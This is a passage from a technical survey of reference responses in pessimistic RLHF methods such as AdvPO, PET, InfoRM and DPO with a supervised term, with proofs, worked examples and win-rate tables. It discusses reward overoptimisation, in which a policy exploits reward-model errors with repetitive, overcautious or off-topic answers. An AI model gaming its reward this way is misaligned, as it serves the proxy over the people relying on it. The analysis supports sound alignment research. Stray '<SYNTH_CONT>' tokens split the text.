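| $u$ | (1, 3) | 2.5 | −0.50 | **0.45** | −2.10 |
| $d$ | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | **0.18** | −4.80 | −1.40 |
| $z$ | (0.5, 3) | 2.0 | −1.00 | 0 | −2.60 |
| $w$ | (0.1, −3) | −1.4 | −4.40 | −9.40 | **0** |

Without a reference, training selects the dull answer $d$, even though its true reward is only 0.2. The least favourable weights for $u$ are about (1.0, −0.5), so its three units of the second feature lower its score instead of raising it. $d$ has none of that feature, so its score is nearly certain.

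With $z$ as the reference, $u$ wins. $u$ and $z$ have the same amount of the second feature, so uncertainty about its weight no longer counts against $u$. The least favourable weights for $u$ are now (0.9, 0.5), and its lead over $z$ shrinks only from 0.5 to 0.45. For $d$, the least favourable weights have moved the other way, to about (1.0, 1.5), where $d$ loses a lot of reward by giving up the second feature.

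With $w$ as the reference, the best policy is to keep producing $w$, whose true reward is −1.4. Every better answer has more of the second feature than $w$, and a plausible weight of −0.5 on that feature would make each of them worse than $w$.

The good reference also makes the outcome less sensitive to $b$, which matters because whoever trains the model has to guess $b$. With $z$ as the reference, $u$ wins for any $b$ below 10, compared with about 0.77 without a reference and about 0.65 with $w$. If $b$ is small enough, the reference makes no difference here because the estimated rewards alone favour $u$.

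In the example, the result without a reference depends on the policy giving a single fixed answer. If the policy can mix answers, the objective favors one that produces $u$ and $w$ half the time each. Their second features cancel, so the average is (0.55, 0) and the worst-case score is 0.495, well above the 0.18 for $d$. The true reward of this policy is 0.55, still far below 2.5, and half of its answers are terrible. Allowing mixtures doesn't change the result with either reference.

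### A floor under the policy

The closed form also gives a guarantee when the region contains the true weights and the true reward is linear in the features. Any policy with a positive worst-case lead over the references then beats them in true reward too. A policy that matches the references' average features has a lead of zero, so if such a policy is available and there is no KL penalty, the policy with the largest worst-case lead has at least as much true reward as the references. In the example, this guaranteed minimum is 2.0 with $z$ and −1.4 with $w$. A better reference raises the minimum, but the guarantee is of little use if training would have exceeded that minimum anyway.

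Zhang and colleagues describe the benefit differently. Their Lemma C.1 says that reference responses keep AdvPO from being "overly or wrongly pessimistic" by pulling the policy towards them. The proof substitutes the least favourable weights back into the policy's average reward, which gives

$$g\cdot\hat\phi \;-\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,g^\top M^{-1} g \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,g^\top M^{-1} z_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\|g - z_{\text{ref}}\|_{M^{-1}}}{b}.$$

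The version without references has only the first two terms, with a different $\lambda$. The extra term is large when the policy's answers resemble the references in directions where the data are sparse. For answer $u$ with reference $z$, the second term is −180.2 and the extra term is 180.1, leaving a penalty of 0.1. For $u$ with reference $w$, the extra term is −1.5, which increases the penalty.

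The lemma requires the references to be reasonably good, meaning that $z_{\text{ref}}\cdot\phi^* > 0$. Zhang and colleagues say that the extra term then guides the policy in a more accurate direction. In the example, $z$ has a true reward of 2.0, so it meets the condition, and it improves the result. The bad reference $w$, with a true reward of −1.4, fails the condition and makes the result worse. But $\phi^*$ doesn't appear in the extra term, and the proof never compares the true rewards of policies trained with and without references. It shows that the references influence the policy, but relies on the condition for the claim that this influence helps. Whether $z_{\text{ref}}\cdot\phi^*$ is positive also depends on where the reward's arbitrary zero point lies.

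A second lemma compares AdvPO with methods that penalise each answer for its own uncertainty. AdvPO is less pessimistic because it penalises the uncertainty of the policy's average features, and the norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms. For the even mixture of $u$ and $w$ without a reference, the penalty is 0.055 on the average features and about 3.0 when each answer is penalised separately. This can also be a drawback, because opposite extremes can cancel in the average, as they do in this mixture, while individual answers remain very uncertain.

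### Training with and without the references

Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO in a simulation designed to provoke overoptimisation. They flipped 30% of the preference labels and set the KL coefficient to zero. PPO's proxy score kept climbing while its gold score peaked and then fell. AdvPO, which used the preferred answer to each prompt as the reference, stayed closer to the starting model and kept a high gold score. AdvPO differed from PPO in both its pessimism and its use of a reference, so the comparison doesn't show what the reference contributed.

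Their experiments with human preference data do include AdvPO without references. The policy and reward model both started from LLaMA-7B, and the KL coefficient was 0.05. The datasets were Anthropic HH, a collection of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 judged the answers and people settled the unclear cases, as in the tests of contrastive rewards. The tests used 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts.

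In the next table, PPO-ref is PPO with the reference score subtracted from a fixed reward. The standard errors are calculated from the win and loss rates and the number of prompts. They account only for the choice of test prompts, not for differences between training runs.

| AdvPO against | Dataset | Won | Tied | Lost | Margin in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO without references | HH | 36.5% | 33% | 30.5% | 6 | 5.8 |
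| AdvPO without references | TL;DR | 74% | 9% | 17% | 57 | 7.6 |
| PPO | HH | 31% | 49% | 20% | 11 | 5.0 |
| PPO | TL;DR | 75% | 7% | 18% | 57 | 7.8 |
| PPO-ref | HH | 35.5% | 39.5% | 25% | 10.5 | 5.4 |
| PPO-ref | TL;DR | 55% | 6% | 39% | 16 | 9.6 |

The usual threshold for ruling out chance is about two standard errors. On HH, adding references to AdvPO brought a gain of 6 points, roughly one standard error, which could be chance. On TL;DR, the gain was 57 points, more than seven standard errors, which sampling noise can't explain. AdvPO with references beat PPO clearly on TL;DR and by just over the threshold on HH. Its margin over PPO-ref fell short of the threshold on both datasets, though very narrowly on HH.

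Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to the quality of the references, which they describe as good for TL;DR and noisy and uneven for HH. This fits the lemma, but they didn't estimate $z_{\text{ref}}\cdot\phi^*$ for either dataset or vary the quality of the references within one dataset. The datasets also differ in other ways. Summarising a post is a narrower task than open-ended dialogue. In the simulation, the proxy reward model was right on 76% of held-out TL;DR pairs but only 69% of HH pairs. HH also has no demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, so the HH models learned from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training on TL;DR with good references and again with deliberately poor ones would separate these explanations.

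On TL;DR, AdvPO's margin was 57 points over PPO but only 16 over PPO-ref. The table doesn't directly compare PPO and PPO-ref, but under the Bradley-Terry model the results imply that PPO-ref would win about 75% of its decided comparisons with PPO, and that AdvPO without references would roughly tie with PPO. So most of the benefit of references on TL;DR seems to appear even when the reward is fixed and there is no pessimism, although algebraically subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged in that case.

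The way the training code scales rewards may explain part of the 57-point gain. After subtraction, Zhang and colleagues rescale AdvPO's reward with the same kind of multiplier as in the contrastive-reward experiments, which weakens the KL penalty. If PPO-ref used the same step, it would have trained with a different effective penalty from PPO. Lower variance is another possible explanation. The gain is good evidence that adding references to this training recipe helped on TL;DR, but much weaker evidence that it helped by changing the least favourable reward function.

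The results also complicate the claim that less pessimism is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that uses the same uncertainty estimate but penalises each answer separately, without references. On TL;DR, this version beat PPO by 20 points and lost to full AdvPO by 37. AdvPO without references lost to full AdvPO by 57, so the more pessimistic method seems to have done better when neither used references. On HH the order was reversed, with the per-answer version losing to full AdvPO by 11.5 points and AdvPO without references losing by 6. Cancellation between very different answers might explain the TL;DR result, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

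### Pessimism inside the reward model

Later methods apply the same kind of pessimism at other stages of training. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself pessimistic before policy training begins. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_r}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \eta\,L_D(r).$$

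Here $L_D(r)$ is the usual loss on the preference data and $\eta$ sets its weight. The policy $\pi_r$ uses best-of-$n$ sampling (also called rejection sampling), which draws $n$ answers from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score under $r$. Fine-tuning lowers the scores of these winners relative to the reference, while $L_D$ keeps the reward model consistent with people's choices. Fine-tuning can lower a score that is high because of an error in the reward model with little increase in $L_D$, whereas lowering the score of an answer like those that people preferred would raise $L_D$.

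This kind of adversarial training is often unstable because the policy has to adapt to a changing reward model. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids training a policy at this stage. For any reward model, ranking the samples by that model's own scores does at least as well as any other ranking, so drawing samples solves the policy side of the problem and only the reward model needs training.

The reference policy is the supervised model at a low sampling temperature, which makes its answers less varied. It serves as a source of reference responses, since PET uses the scores of its answers and not the probabilities it gives them. PET depends on these responses because subtracting the same constant from every score leaves $L_D$ unchanged. Fine-tuning could therefore keep lowering its objective without learning anything about which answers are overrated, if the reference term didn't cancel the constant.

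Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the resulting best-of-$n$ policy can fall short of any other best-of-$n$ policy, assuming that the reward model can represent the true reward. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and is larger when the data poorly determine the reward difference between the other policy and the reference. The theorem doesn't require the reference to be good.

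In their experiments, they trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on TL;DR and had Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct compare the summaries with human-written ones. Best-of-64 sampling won 39.2% of these comparisons with the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% with the ordinary one. The advantage was 9.8 points with 16 samples and 2.6 points with 128. The results with PPO depended heavily on the KL penalty:

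| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, PPO collapsed on the ordinary reward model but did well on the pessimistic one. It did so even though the policy ended with a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, compared with 9.2 for ordinary PPO with the penalty. PET can therefore replace the penalty, but its best win rate is almost the same as that of ordinary PPO with the penalty. In direct comparisons, the unpenalised PET policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time against six alternatives.

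PET had a clearer advantage on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. One language model supplied the preference labels and graded the results, so the true reward was known. PET with PPO scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues didn't test PET with a better or worse reference, so these gains are evidence for the whole method and not for the choice of reference.

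### Distance from typical reference features

The reference can also define which answers count as unusual. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each prompt and answer into a vector $h$ of 128 or 256 numbers. To keep the model from relying on incidental features such as length, the training objective favours information that helps predict people's preferences and penalises the rest.

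Answers that exploited the reward model stood out in this compressed space. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 flag answers that were repetitive, overcautious or off topic, and found that these lay far from the supervised model's answers across four language models and 15 datasets. The pattern did not appear in the features of a standard reward model. They therefore penalise distance from the supervised model's answers during policy training:

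$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \gamma\,\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}\Big].$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average of $h$ over the supervised model's answers, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. So $\mu$ has the same role as $z_{\text{ref}}$, with the supervised model's answers as the reference responses. Unlike AdvPO's penalty, this one applies to each answer separately, so it is more pessimistic for a policy that gives varied answers.

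Miao and colleagues present the penalty as equivalent to pessimistic training, but their derivation doesn't produce the reference. They start from a region of plausible weights built from differences between preferred and rejected answers, which better reflects what can be learned from comparisons. They approximate the region's shape with the covariance of the features of the supervised model's answers, assuming that these features average zero. The worst case for each answer gives a penalty on the distance of $h$ from zero, and they then replace zero with $\mu$. If the assumption held exactly, $\mu$ would be zero and the replacement would change nothing. AdvPO justifies the reference better. It subtracts the reference's score before taking the worst case, which centres the penalty on the reference whether or not the features average zero.

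The penalty improved the trained policies, but by different amounts on different tasks. With Llama2-7B and GPT-4 as the judge, InfoRM with the penalty beat InfoRM without it by 22.9 points on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, but by only 4 points on its helpfulness prompts and 1 point on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Its margin over InfoRM with a KL penalty was larger on helpfulness (44 points) than on harmlessness (5.8). Penalising distance in the compressed space seems to restrict helpful answers less than penalising changes in the policy's probabilities, while still limiting harmful ones. These comparisons remove or replace the whole penalty, and none keeps it while moving its centre from $\mu$ to zero, which would show whether the reference itself helps.

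## How good, and how well covered by the data, a reference must be

Zhang and colleagues argue that references help AdvPO when $z_{\text{ref}}\cdot\phi^* > 0$, meaning that the average true reward of the reference responses is positive. Theorems about pessimistic training on a fixed set of comparisons depend instead on coverage, which is how well the comparisons determine the reward difference between the reference and the answers that training ought to find. These theorems don't require the average reward to be positive, so they still hold when the references are bad, but their guarantees may then be nearly worthless.

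### A reference vector

Zhu and colleagues study a reward model of the same linear form, $\phi\cdot e(x,y)$, and also score each policy with the least favourable weights in a region around the estimate $\hat\phi$. They define the region with a different matrix:

$$\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_{\Sigma+\epsilon I} \le b, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(e(x_i,y_w)-e(x_i,y_l)\big)\big(e(x_i,y_w)-e(x_i,y_l)\big)^\top.$$

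The sum runs over the $n$ comparisons. It uses the difference between the two answers in each pair, whereas AdvPO's matrix $M$ uses the answers themselves. For a policy with average features $g$, the worst case is

$$\min_{\phi}\,(g-v)\cdot\phi \;=\; (g-v)\cdot\hat\phi \;-\; b\,\|g-v\|_{(\Sigma+\epsilon I)^{-1}},$$

and training picks the policy with the highest value. The reference vector $v$ can be any vector of the right length. If $v = z_{\text{ref}}$, this is AdvPO's objective with $\Sigma$ in place of $M$ and no KL penalty.

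Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward, $\hat\pi$ the trained policy, and $\pi^*$ the best policy, with average features $g^*$. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that, with high probability, the trained policy's shortfall is at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2b\,\|g^*-v\|_{(\Sigma+\epsilon I)^{-1}}.$$

The radius $b$ measures uncertainty about the weights and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The other factor depends on coverage and is large if the best policy differs from $v$ in features that rarely differed between the compared answers.

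The proof starts from the fact that the true weights lie in the region, so the trained policy's true lead over $v$ is at least its worst-case lead. Training maximises the worst-case lead, so the trained policy's worst-case lead is at least as large as the best policy's. The best policy's worst-case lead is at most $2b\,\|g^*-v\|$ below its true lead, because the least favourable weights and the true weights are each within $b$ of the estimate. The same proof works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, and it doesn't use the true reward of $v$.

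An example from the paper shows why the choice of $v$ matters. There is one prompt with two answers, whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The answers differ only in the second feature, so $\Sigma$ has a 1 in the lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. With $v = 0$, the uncertainty about the first answer is

$$\|(1,1)\|_{(\Sigma+\epsilon I)^{-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\frac{1}{1+\epsilon}},$$

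which is about 10 for $\epsilon = 0.01$, about 100 for $\epsilon = 0.0001$, and unbounded as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. Almost all of it comes from the first feature. Both answers have the same amount of that feature, so no number of comparisons can determine its weight. With $v = (1,0)$ the first feature cancels, and the uncertainty is $\sqrt{1/(1+\epsilon)}$, which is never more than 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing the most common feature vector in the data as $v$. This is a rule about coverage, not about quality.

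Subtracting a constant vector $v$ from the features can change the policy under their pessimistic objective, although they remark that it doesn't. Their remark is true for a fixed reward function. Suppose the estimated weight of the second feature is 0.3, $b = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$. With $v = 0$, both answers have a penalty of about 50, and the penalties differ by only 0.0025, so training picks $(1,1)$ for its higher estimated reward. With $v = (1,0)$, the penalty is 0.5 for $(1,1)$ and zero for $(1,0)$, so training picks $(1,0)$. If the estimate is right, using the reference lowers the policy's true reward by 0.3, even though it reduces the bound on the shortfall from 100 to 1.

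The bound is also far too loose to give useful numbers for a language model. With rewards between −5 and 5, 4,096 features and 65,000 comparisons, $b$ is about 38 times an unspecified constant. The theory is more useful for showing what makes learning hard. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers in which maximising the estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short on average, however many comparisons there are. On the same problem, the shortfall of pessimistic training shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also prove that, for $v = 0$, no method can improve on the worst-case dependence on coverage by more than a constant factor.

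### A guarantee for any reference

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that rewards are linear. They start from any class of reward functions, such as neural networks of a given size, and keep those that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one. Training then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case lead over a reference:

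$$\max_\pi \min_{r}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_{\text{ref}}\sim\rho}\big[r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big).$$

The reference responses are drawn from the distribution $\rho$. The objective needs a reference because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards. More comparisons can reduce uncertainty about the difference between a policy's average reward and the reference's, but not about the policy's average reward itself.

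Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) subtract no explicit reference in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They assume instead that every reward lies between 0 and a known maximum. This keeps the worst case finite, but it can introduce an implicit reference. If the reward class contains every shifted copy of a reward function that stays within these limits, the copy least favourable to the policy is the one whose lowest reward is 0. The policy's score is then the difference between its reward and that of the answer the function rates lowest. For a language model, that answer would probably be gibberish, which preference datasets rarely contain.

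To measure coverage without the linear form, Zhan and colleagues define a concentrability coefficient. For a reward function $r$ and two answers to the same prompt, let

$$h_r(y,y') = \big[r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big] - \big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]$$

be the amount by which $r$ underestimates the lead of $y$ over $y'$. For a target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ that training should match, the coefficient is

$$C(\pi_{\text{tar}},\rho) = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r}\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{tar}},\,y'\sim\rho}\big[h_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim D}\big[h_r(y,y')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

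The numerator is the average error in the target's lead over the reference. The denominator is the typical error on pairs like those in the dataset. If the coefficient is small, any reward function that is accurate on such pairs can't badly underestimate the target's lead. If it is infinite, no amount of data will rule out a large underestimate. Overestimates don't count, because training already uses worst-case rewards. For linear rewards, the coefficient is at most $\|g_{\text{tar}}-z_{\text{ref}}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, the coverage factor in Zhu and colleagues' bound with $v = z_{\text{ref}}$.

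The trained policy's shortfall against the target is at most proportional to $C/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so doubling the coefficient $C$ quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee. Zhan and colleagues recommend drawing the references from the dataset's own answers. $C$ is then at most the square root of the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability in the data. For example, if no answer is more than 100 times as likely under the target as in the data, $C$ is at most 10.

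But for text, these ratios multiply across tokens. If a policy is 1.1 times as likely as the data to choose each of 100 tokens, it is nearly 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole answer. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step well is not enough when people compare whole sequences. The coefficient stays manageable only if the class of reward functions has some structure, such as linearity, that makes comparisons of some answers informative about others.

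If the target is the reference itself, the coefficient is zero, because every reward function gives the reference a lead of zero over itself. The bound then becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\rho),$$

so the trained policy does at least as well as the reference. This is the same minimum as in AdvPO's linear case, now for a general class of reward functions. It relies on several assumptions:

- Labelers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model or a similar known rule.
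- The true reward function is in the class, and all rewards in the class are bounded.
- Training finds the exact solution of the max-min problem, which Zhan and colleagues acknowledge is computationally hard in general.

The guarantee holds with high probability and only on average over prompts. Estimating the reference's average score from a sample adds a small error. A KL penalty also weakens the guarantee, because imitating the references can incur a large penalty. The guarantee applies even if the reference is gibberish, but it only ensures that the policy will be no worse than the reference.

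### From pessimism to imitation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turn a similar objective into one that is easy to train. They replace the hard limit on how badly a reward function may fit the data with the preference loss $L_D(r)$:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y_{\text{ref}}\sim\rho}\big[r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+L_D(r)\Big\}.$$

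The least favourable function makes the policy's lead small without fitting the comparisons too badly, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two. Liu, Lu and colleagues call $\rho$ the baseline policy, which is unrelated to the baseline objective defined earlier.

Their derivation begins by swapping the maximum and the minimum, which they show is valid for linear rewards and some wider classes. For a fixed $r$, the best policy is then the familiar $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Writing $Z_r(x)$ for the sum that makes its probabilities add up to one, the reward is

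$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x),$$

and the best policy's average reward minus its KL penalty is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. Subtracting the reference response's reward gives

$$\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)}.$$

The term $Z_r(x)$, a sum over every possible answer that nobody could compute, has cancelled. It also cancels in $L_D$, which depends only on reward differences and becomes the loss that DPO uses. Dropping the constant $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$ leaves

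$$\min_\pi\; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_{\text{ref}}\sim\rho}\big[-\log\pi(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the supervised loss for imitating the reference responses. DPO's loss only increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so both probabilities can fall while answers outside the dataset become more likely. The supervised term directly increases the probability of the reference response.

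Liu, Lu and colleagues require only that the data cover the reference. In their experiments, they use the preferred answer from each pair as the reference, so their method becomes DPO plus supervised training on the preferred answers. These answers are in the dataset by definition and are on average somewhat better than the dataset as a whole. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two answers' rewards differ by 0.8, the preferred answer's reward is on average 0.15 above the midpoint of the two rewards.

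The paper illustrates the method with three possible answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset has a single comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$, and the reference model gives $a$ and $b$ the same probability. The paper uses $a$ as the reference response. The other two choices in the table follow from the same loss with $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

| Reference response | Policy with the lowest loss | Average true reward |
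|---|---|---|
| None (DPO alone) | Any mixture of $a$ and $c$ that includes some $a$ | Anywhere between 0 and 1 |
| $a$ | Always $a$ | 1 |
| $b$ | $a$ 91% of the time, $b$ 9% | 0.95 |
| $c$ | Almost always $c$ | Almost 0 |

DPO alone drives the probability of $b$ to zero but doesn't determine how to divide the rest between $a$ and $c$, so half of the policy's answers could be $c$. Adding $b$ as the reference removes $c$ entirely, even though the labeler rejected $b$. A rejected answer works as the reference here because the data compare $b$ with $a$, so the preference loss moves the policy from $b$ to $a$. The preference loss can't move the policy away from $c$ because no comparison involves $c$.

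The formal guarantee for this method is a little weaker than Zhan and colleagues'. Its bound on the shortfall contains $C^2 + 1$ where theirs contains $C$, and it also includes the KL divergence of the target from the reference model. Choosing the reference as the target makes $C$ zero but leaves the other terms, so the policy can end up below the reference by an amount that shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$. For two of the Zephyr chat models, adding the reference term to the DPO loss improved results on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Because the losses differ only in that term, this is evidence that preferred answers make useful references, but it doesn't show whether their quality or their coverage is responsible.

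### Problems with requiring a positive reward

AdvPO's condition depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose every answer has a third feature equal to 1, so the good answers $u$ and $z$ from the four-answer example have features $(1,3,1)$ and $(0.5,3,1)$. If the true weights are $(1,0.5,0)$, the reference $z$ has a true reward of 2 and $u$ has 2.5. If they are $(1,0.5,-3)$, $z$ has −1 and $u$ has −0.5. In both cases $u$ leads by 0.5 and labelers prefer it 62% of the time. No set of comparisons could distinguish the two cases, and AdvPO would train the same policy in both. Adding the reference therefore has the same effect, yet the condition holds in one case and fails in the other.

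A convention can fix the zero point of the reward, but only some conventions make the condition useful. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero at the average reward of the human-written summaries. If the true reward had its zero there, those summaries would fail the condition as references, however good they were. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to add up to zero. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own feature, this sets the average reward of all possible answers to zero. Almost any sensible reference would then pass, since most possible strings of text are nonsense.

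With absolute labels, a reference can be judged without an arbitrary zero. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study how to pick a good answer from several produced by a fixed reference model. They assume that labelers accept or reject each answer, which gives it a reward of 1 or 0. They count the reference model as fairly good if, for almost every prompt, it has at least some fixed chance of producing an acceptable answer. With a 10% chance, 30 samples include at least one acceptable answer about 95% of the time. This definition applies to each prompt separately, whereas $z_{\text{ref}}$ is an average in which excellent references for some prompts can offset terrible ones for others.

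Even with an agreed zero point, the sign can be misleading. The references enter AdvPO's objective through the extra term $g^\top M^{-1}z_{\text{ref}}/\lambda$, which pushes the policy's features in the direction $M^{-1}z_{\text{ref}}$ rather than $z_{\text{ref}}$. Take

$$M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 10\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \phi^* = (1,-0.5), \qquad z_{\text{ref}} = (1,1).$$

The reference's true reward is $z_{\text{ref}}\cdot\phi^* = 0.5$, so it meets the condition. But $M^{-1}z_{\text{ref}} = (1,10)$, and moving in that direction changes the true reward at a rate of $1 - 5 = -4$. The second feature makes answers worse, but the objective pushes the policy most strongly towards it because the data determine its weight poorly. A reference at $(-1,-1)$ would have a true reward of −0.5 and fail the condition, but it would push the policy towards higher true reward.

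But the extra term and the rest of the uncertainty penalty together push the policy in the direction $M^{-1}(z_{\text{ref}}-g)$, which depends on where the policy is. From $g = (0,0)$, the reference at $(1,1)$ gives the same harmful push as before, at least at first. From $g = (0,2)$, where the policy already has too much of the second feature, the direction is $(1,-10)$ and the true reward rises at a rate of 6. The same reference can therefore help one policy and harm another, so no condition on the reference alone can determine whether it helps.

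Building $M$ from single answers causes a further problem. Suppose that the dataset contains 100 comparisons of Zhu and colleagues' two answers, $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Ignoring the small term $\epsilon I$,

$$M = 100\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \frac{1}{100}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Under $M$, the uncertainty is $0.10b$ for a one-unit difference in the first feature and $0.14b$ for a one-unit difference in the second. The first feature's weight therefore seems better known, although the comparisons contain no information about it. If the policy can produce an answer with features $(2,0)$, AdvPO would apply only a small penalty to its lead over $(1,0)$, however wrong the estimated weight might be.

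This undermines the claim that the region contains the true weights. Zhang and colleagues' proof bounds the error in $\hat\phi$ by a measure of how far the predicted choice probabilities are from the true ones. In this example, an error of 5 in the first weight leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the bound is zero. The error as measured by $M$ is large, so the inequality fails. AdvPO's guarantee of doing at least as well as its references depends on the region containing the true weights, so it can fail too. Replacing $M$ with Zhu and colleagues' $\Sigma$ would fix this, because $\Sigma$ has no information about the first feature either.

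### In defence of the condition

The condition is defensible as a rule of thumb if the zero point is set at the average true reward of the policy that the baseline objective would produce. A positive reward then means that the references are better than what training would achieve without them, so training with them must help if the max-min guarantee holds. This reading fits the intuition behind Lemma C.1, and it still holds when a constant is added to every reward, because the zero moves by the same amount.

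The objection about direction is also weaker when the data cover all the relevant features about equally, because $M^{-1}$ is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and $\phi^*\cdot M^{-1}z_{\text{ref}}$ and $\phi^*\cdot z_{\text{ref}}$ have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues' advice is sounder than the inequality they offer in support of it, since they suggest using annotated good responses or samples from the supervised model, which will usually be both decent and similar to answers in the data.

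### Quality and coverage together

Zhu and colleagues' bound holds with any policy as the target, which leads to a condition that covers both quality and coverage. With $v = z_{\text{ref}}$, a matrix $\Sigma$ that has an inverse, and no KL penalty, the policy trained with references satisfies

$$J(\pi_{\text{with}}) \;\ge\; \max_\pi\Big\{J(\pi) - 2b\,\|g_\pi - z_{\text{ref}}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\Big\}.$$

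The references are sure to help if the right side is greater than $J(\pi_{\text{base}})$, the true reward of the baseline policy. This holds if the references are better than $\pi_{\text{base}}$, since there is no uncertainty about how a policy that imitates them compares with them. It also holds if some policy beats $\pi_{\text{base}}$ by more than twice the uncertainty about that policy's lead over the references, even if the references are worse than $\pi_{\text{base}}$.

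The two-feature example shows how coverage can matter more than quality. The true weights are again $(1,0.5)$, the estimated weights equal them, and $b = 1$. The inverse of $\Sigma$ has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal, so comparisons determine the first feature's weight well and the second's poorly. The possible answers are $u = (1,3)$, $z = (0.5,3)$ and a new answer $q = (2.2,0)$, with true rewards of 2.5, 2.0 and 2.2.

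| Reference | Its true reward | Uncertainty about the lead of $u$ | Guaranteed reward | Training selects | True reward reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($v = 0$) | – | 3.0 | 1.8 | $q$ about 99% of the time | 2.2 |
| $z$ | 2.0 | 0.05 | 2.4 | $u$ | 2.5 |
| $q$ | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | $q$ | 2.2 |

The better reference, $q$, brings no gain. It has none of the second feature, so moving from $q$ to $u$ relies on a weight that the comparisons barely determine. The worse reference, $z$, has as much of the second feature as $u$, so the comparisons determine the difference between $z$ and $u$ well. Training with $z$ reaches the best answer, even though the reward of $z$ itself is below what the baseline objective reaches.

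This second way of helping matters because ordinary training often produces a policy better than its references. Stiennon and colleagues' policy outperformed the human-written summaries, so a guarantee of matching them would have added nothing. References like these could still help pessimistic training if they resembled the best summaries in the features that comparisons leave most uncertain.

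## Reference responses as the standard for grading answers

In the methods described so far, the scores come from a reward function fitted to people's comparisons, and the reference response only shifts or constrains them. A reference can also be the standard that answers are graded against. Some methods give an answer a higher reward the closer it is to the reference. Others have a language model judge read the reference before choosing between two of the policy's answers. Neither approach needs people to compare answers, which is useful when good answers are easier to get than comparisons.

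The two kinds of method need different baselines. For methods that use a judge, the baseline is the same training with the reference removed from the judge's prompt. When similarity to the reference is the whole reward, there is no reward without the reference, so the most informative comparison is with supervised training on the same references. This comparison shows whether grading answers against the references works better than imitating them.

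### Similarity as the reward

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reference Answers*, introduce a method called RefAlign that measures similarity with BERTScore. A small language model turns each token of the answer and the reference into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then looks up the closest match in the answer for each token of the reference, and averages the results:

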